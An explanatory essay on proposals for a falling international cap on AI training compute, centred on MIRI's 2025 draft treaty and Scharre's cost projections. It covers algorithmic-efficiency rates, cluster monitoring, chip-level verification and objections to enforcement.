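Export controls are meant to keep one country ahead of another. People who think advanced AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands want a limit that also applies to the leading country. A cap on training compute has to fall over time to keep everyone below a given level of capability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

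The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and for governments to "move it downward over the coming years". Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a draft treaty built around such a ceiling. MIRI researchers published a much more detailed draft treaty in November 2025.

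### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. Countries could keep using the models they already have.

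| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100e | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

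The main cap is about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra and a third of that used for DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to allow for better methods.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, these chips would perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore train small models but would find it impractical to exceed the main cap.

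Smaller clusters would be harder to find. The plan is to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Bringing the smallest under monitoring would take two years, although the agreement gives countries only 120 days to declare all of them. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could break the main cap in about four months.

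### Who would lower the caps

The coalition would have a technical body and a governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body would test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits were still low enough. In an emergency, its director could immediately lower the caps, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it.

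The draft has no timetable for lowering the caps. If the United States and China disagree about lowering them, the caps stay where they are and allow more capable models as training methods improve. An automatic yearly cut that continues unless both governments agree to stop it would avoid this problem.

Instead, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on stopping methods from improving. They have little choice if the agreement is to last for decades. If efficiency tripled every year, holding capability constant for 20 years would require lowering the cap to about 3 × 10^14 operations, which an H100 can perform in less than a second.

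The agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but millions of people know the basics of the field.

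### How fast a cap has to fall

If the research restrictions fail and efficiency improves threefold a year, the cap has to fall by the same factor each year to hold capability constant. Over five years, a cap of 10^24 operations would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, to about 4 × 10^21. If compute per dollar also doubles every two years, each operation becomes 5.7 times cheaper over the same period. A run at the new cap would then cost about 1,400 times less than a run at the original cap did five years earlier.

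The table assumes a rent of $2 per H100-hour and the same chip speeds as above. The last column is for a top gaming card that has a fifth of an H100's speed today and doubles in speed every two years.

| Years from now | Cap that holds capability constant | Cost of a run at the cap | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | $560,000 | 2 years | 160 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $130,000 | 8 months | 38 years |
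| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | $7,300 | 27 days | 2 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | $410 | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $23 | 8 hours | 2 days |

These chip speeds are optimistic. DeepSeek needed about three times as many chip-hours per operation to train V3 as these speeds imply, but that would delay the figures in the table by only about a year. A single gaming card would also run short of memory, since training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Training might require several cards or a slower method that uses less memory.

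The limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall as well. If it falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100e drops below one H100 in about two and a half years. After three years, a single new gaming card exceeds it. To maintain the original level of control, a government would then have to monitor home computers. Ordinary hardware would set a lower bound on any workable limit, as it did for supercomputers in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

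People can already run capable models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of six to 12 months earlier, at least on benchmarks. A training cap would not stop people from running a model whose weights are already public, so governments would have to impose the cap before anyone published a dangerous model.

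### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate is fairly conventional. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a higher central estimate of sixfold, though its range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Epoch AI's latest best guess is tenfold. The 60-fold estimate came from MIRI itself, a month after the draft agreement, although its author prefers the median across capability levels, which is about 16-fold.

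| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap needed after five years | Time until one new gaming card exceeds the cluster limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^21 | 3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2 years |
| 10 times | 10^19 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1 year |

The last row is not believable as a five-year forecast, because an H100 would reach that cap in just over a second. The 60-fold estimate describes how quickly developers catch up with existing models, partly by copying them. Under a cap, nobody would be training stronger models for them to copy.

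A falling cap might also slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past innovations helped large training runs much more than small ones. The cap would push developers towards smaller runs as it fell.

But gains can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the cap once a year could fall two years behind after a single discovery. Even without such a discovery, the proposed cap is already out of date. In the year since MIRI published it, 10^24 operations have become enough to achieve what took 3 × 10^24 then, or 10^25 at Epoch AI's rate.

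### Scharre's projections and what has happened since

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made similar calculations for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, growing about 2.7-fold a year, and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. On these assumptions, the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 would fall from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024, or to $7 million for a country that could not get better chips.

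This forecast held up well. DeepSeek spent about $5.6 million on V3's final training run in late 2024, and V3 was better than the original GPT-4. Scharre's projection that the largest training run of 2027 would use 2.6 × 10^27 operations also looks reasonable. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, some company will pass that figure in the middle of 2027.

Scharre's forecast for countries under export controls was less accurate. He expected their costs for matching the frontier to be five times everyone else's by 2025 and about ten times by 2027. He thought they would therefore wait for better methods and reach each capability two to three years late. But the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months this year, according to Epoch AI.

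The forecast assumed perfect controls that limited China to chips from 2020. China actually bought H800s and H20s, smuggled better chips and rented others abroad, so its short lag does not show what strict controls would have done. Distillation also helped China keep up, and would have helped under strict controls too.

One of Scharre's calculations makes catching up look easier than his assumptions imply. He projected that matching the 2026 frontier would cost a restricted country over $10 billion in 2026 but, through better methods alone, only about $50 million in 2030. At his stated rate of improvement, better methods would reduce $10 billion to about $190 million. The $50 million figure seems to include savings from cheaper chips, which he assumed the country could not buy.

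Scharre also asked how long a regulatory threshold stays useful. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Scharre estimated that such a run would cost $155 million in 2024 and still cost $30 million in 2029, so only a few companies would have to report. But he estimated that matching the capabilities of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would cost only about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. If such models turned out to be dangerous, the threshold "may need to decrease over time", but regulators would have to raise it if they wanted to cover only frontier models.

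President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 15 months and long before technical progress could make its threshold useless. The European Union's AI Act still has a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which developers face extra safety obligations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the law has no formula for adjusting this threshold and that experts have recommended raising it to 10^26. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few systems. A declining cap would require governments to keep lowering the limit, affecting more people each time.

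### Slowing the erosion

Controlling chip production would help somewhat. Under the MIRI draft, factories could make AI chips only if inspectors tracked each one from fabrication to installation, and the council could limit annual production. Together with the ban on designing better AI chips, these controls might stop compute from getting cheaper. In the example above, a run at the cap would then become 243 times cheaper over five years instead of 1,400 times.

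If gaming cards stopped getting faster but training methods kept improving, a single card would still exceed the cluster limit after four years instead of three. If restrictions on research also cut the efficiency gain from better methods to 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost 11 years.

Restricting publication alone may not slow research much. Scharre noted in 2024 that leading companies had begun to keep their methods secret, but DeepSeek still came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A ban on the research itself would be stronger, since nobody could legally look for the method. Restricting knowledge has precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. However, a better training method needs only a computer to run it, without the scarce materials that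 a nuclear weapon requires.

Advances in AI have made a research ban harder to enforce. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI agents now do a substantial share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so inspectors would also have to check what people were using permitted models to do. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that this could be much harder.

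### Verification with chips

Inspectors need to tell whether a monitored chip is training a new model or running an existing one. A data centre's power use and network traffic already give clues, and software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work. Inspectors could also replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Training needs far more communication between chips than running a model does, so the chips could still serve users but would be poor at training.

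Meters inside the chips would be more precise. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance of computation, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out unless its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's software.

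Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, at a threefold yearly gain, the cap would have to be about 400 to 6,600 times lower. Scher and colleagues expect chip security features to need another two to five years of development. Fitting them to existing chips might then take another one to two years, if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, the agreement would rely on resident inspectors.

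Governments could start with measures short of a training cap. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording its owner in an international register. Random audits would come next, followed by security features on the chips. Only countries with approved AI regulation could import the chips. The register would make clusters easier to find later, whether or not governments agreed on a cap.

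### Objections

The most immediate objection is that governments will not agree. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with information sharing and secure communication channels, like the hotline that the US government took steps to set up in September. They argue that the agreement must eventually cover every country. If only the United States and China stopped, companies elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

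Enforcement is also dangerous. The draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, including in countries that never joined. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the global government needed to enforce a pause would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny". Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their reply is strongest if superintelligence is close. But the objection gets stronger as the cap falls, because monitoring ordinary people's computers requires much more power over them than monitoring a few thousand data centres does.

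The burden on ordinary computing would grow in the same way. At first, only organisations with more than 16 H100s would have to put them in monitored facilities. But if the approval threshold for training also fell threefold a year, it would be about 4 × 10^19 operations after five years, which one H100 can perform in half a day. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve a large share of university research. Restrictions on chip fabrication could also slow improvements in phones and laptops, because factories use some of the same processes to make their chips.

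Progress could also build up under a cap and arrive all at once when the cap ends. Suppose the cap lasted five years, while chip production grew 2.5-fold a year and secret research made methods three times as efficient each year. Developers could then have almost 100 times as many operations available as today and get 243 times as much out of each. Their effective compute could jump by a factor of about 24,000 within months, leaving little time to learn from models of intermediate strength. The draft's limits on chip production and research would reduce this jump, but only to the extent that countries obeyed them.

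A country could leave the agreement and resume training quickly, even without any new chips or methods. At 30% of peak speed, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a country determined to race might refuse. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the world would also lose the permitted uses of AI.
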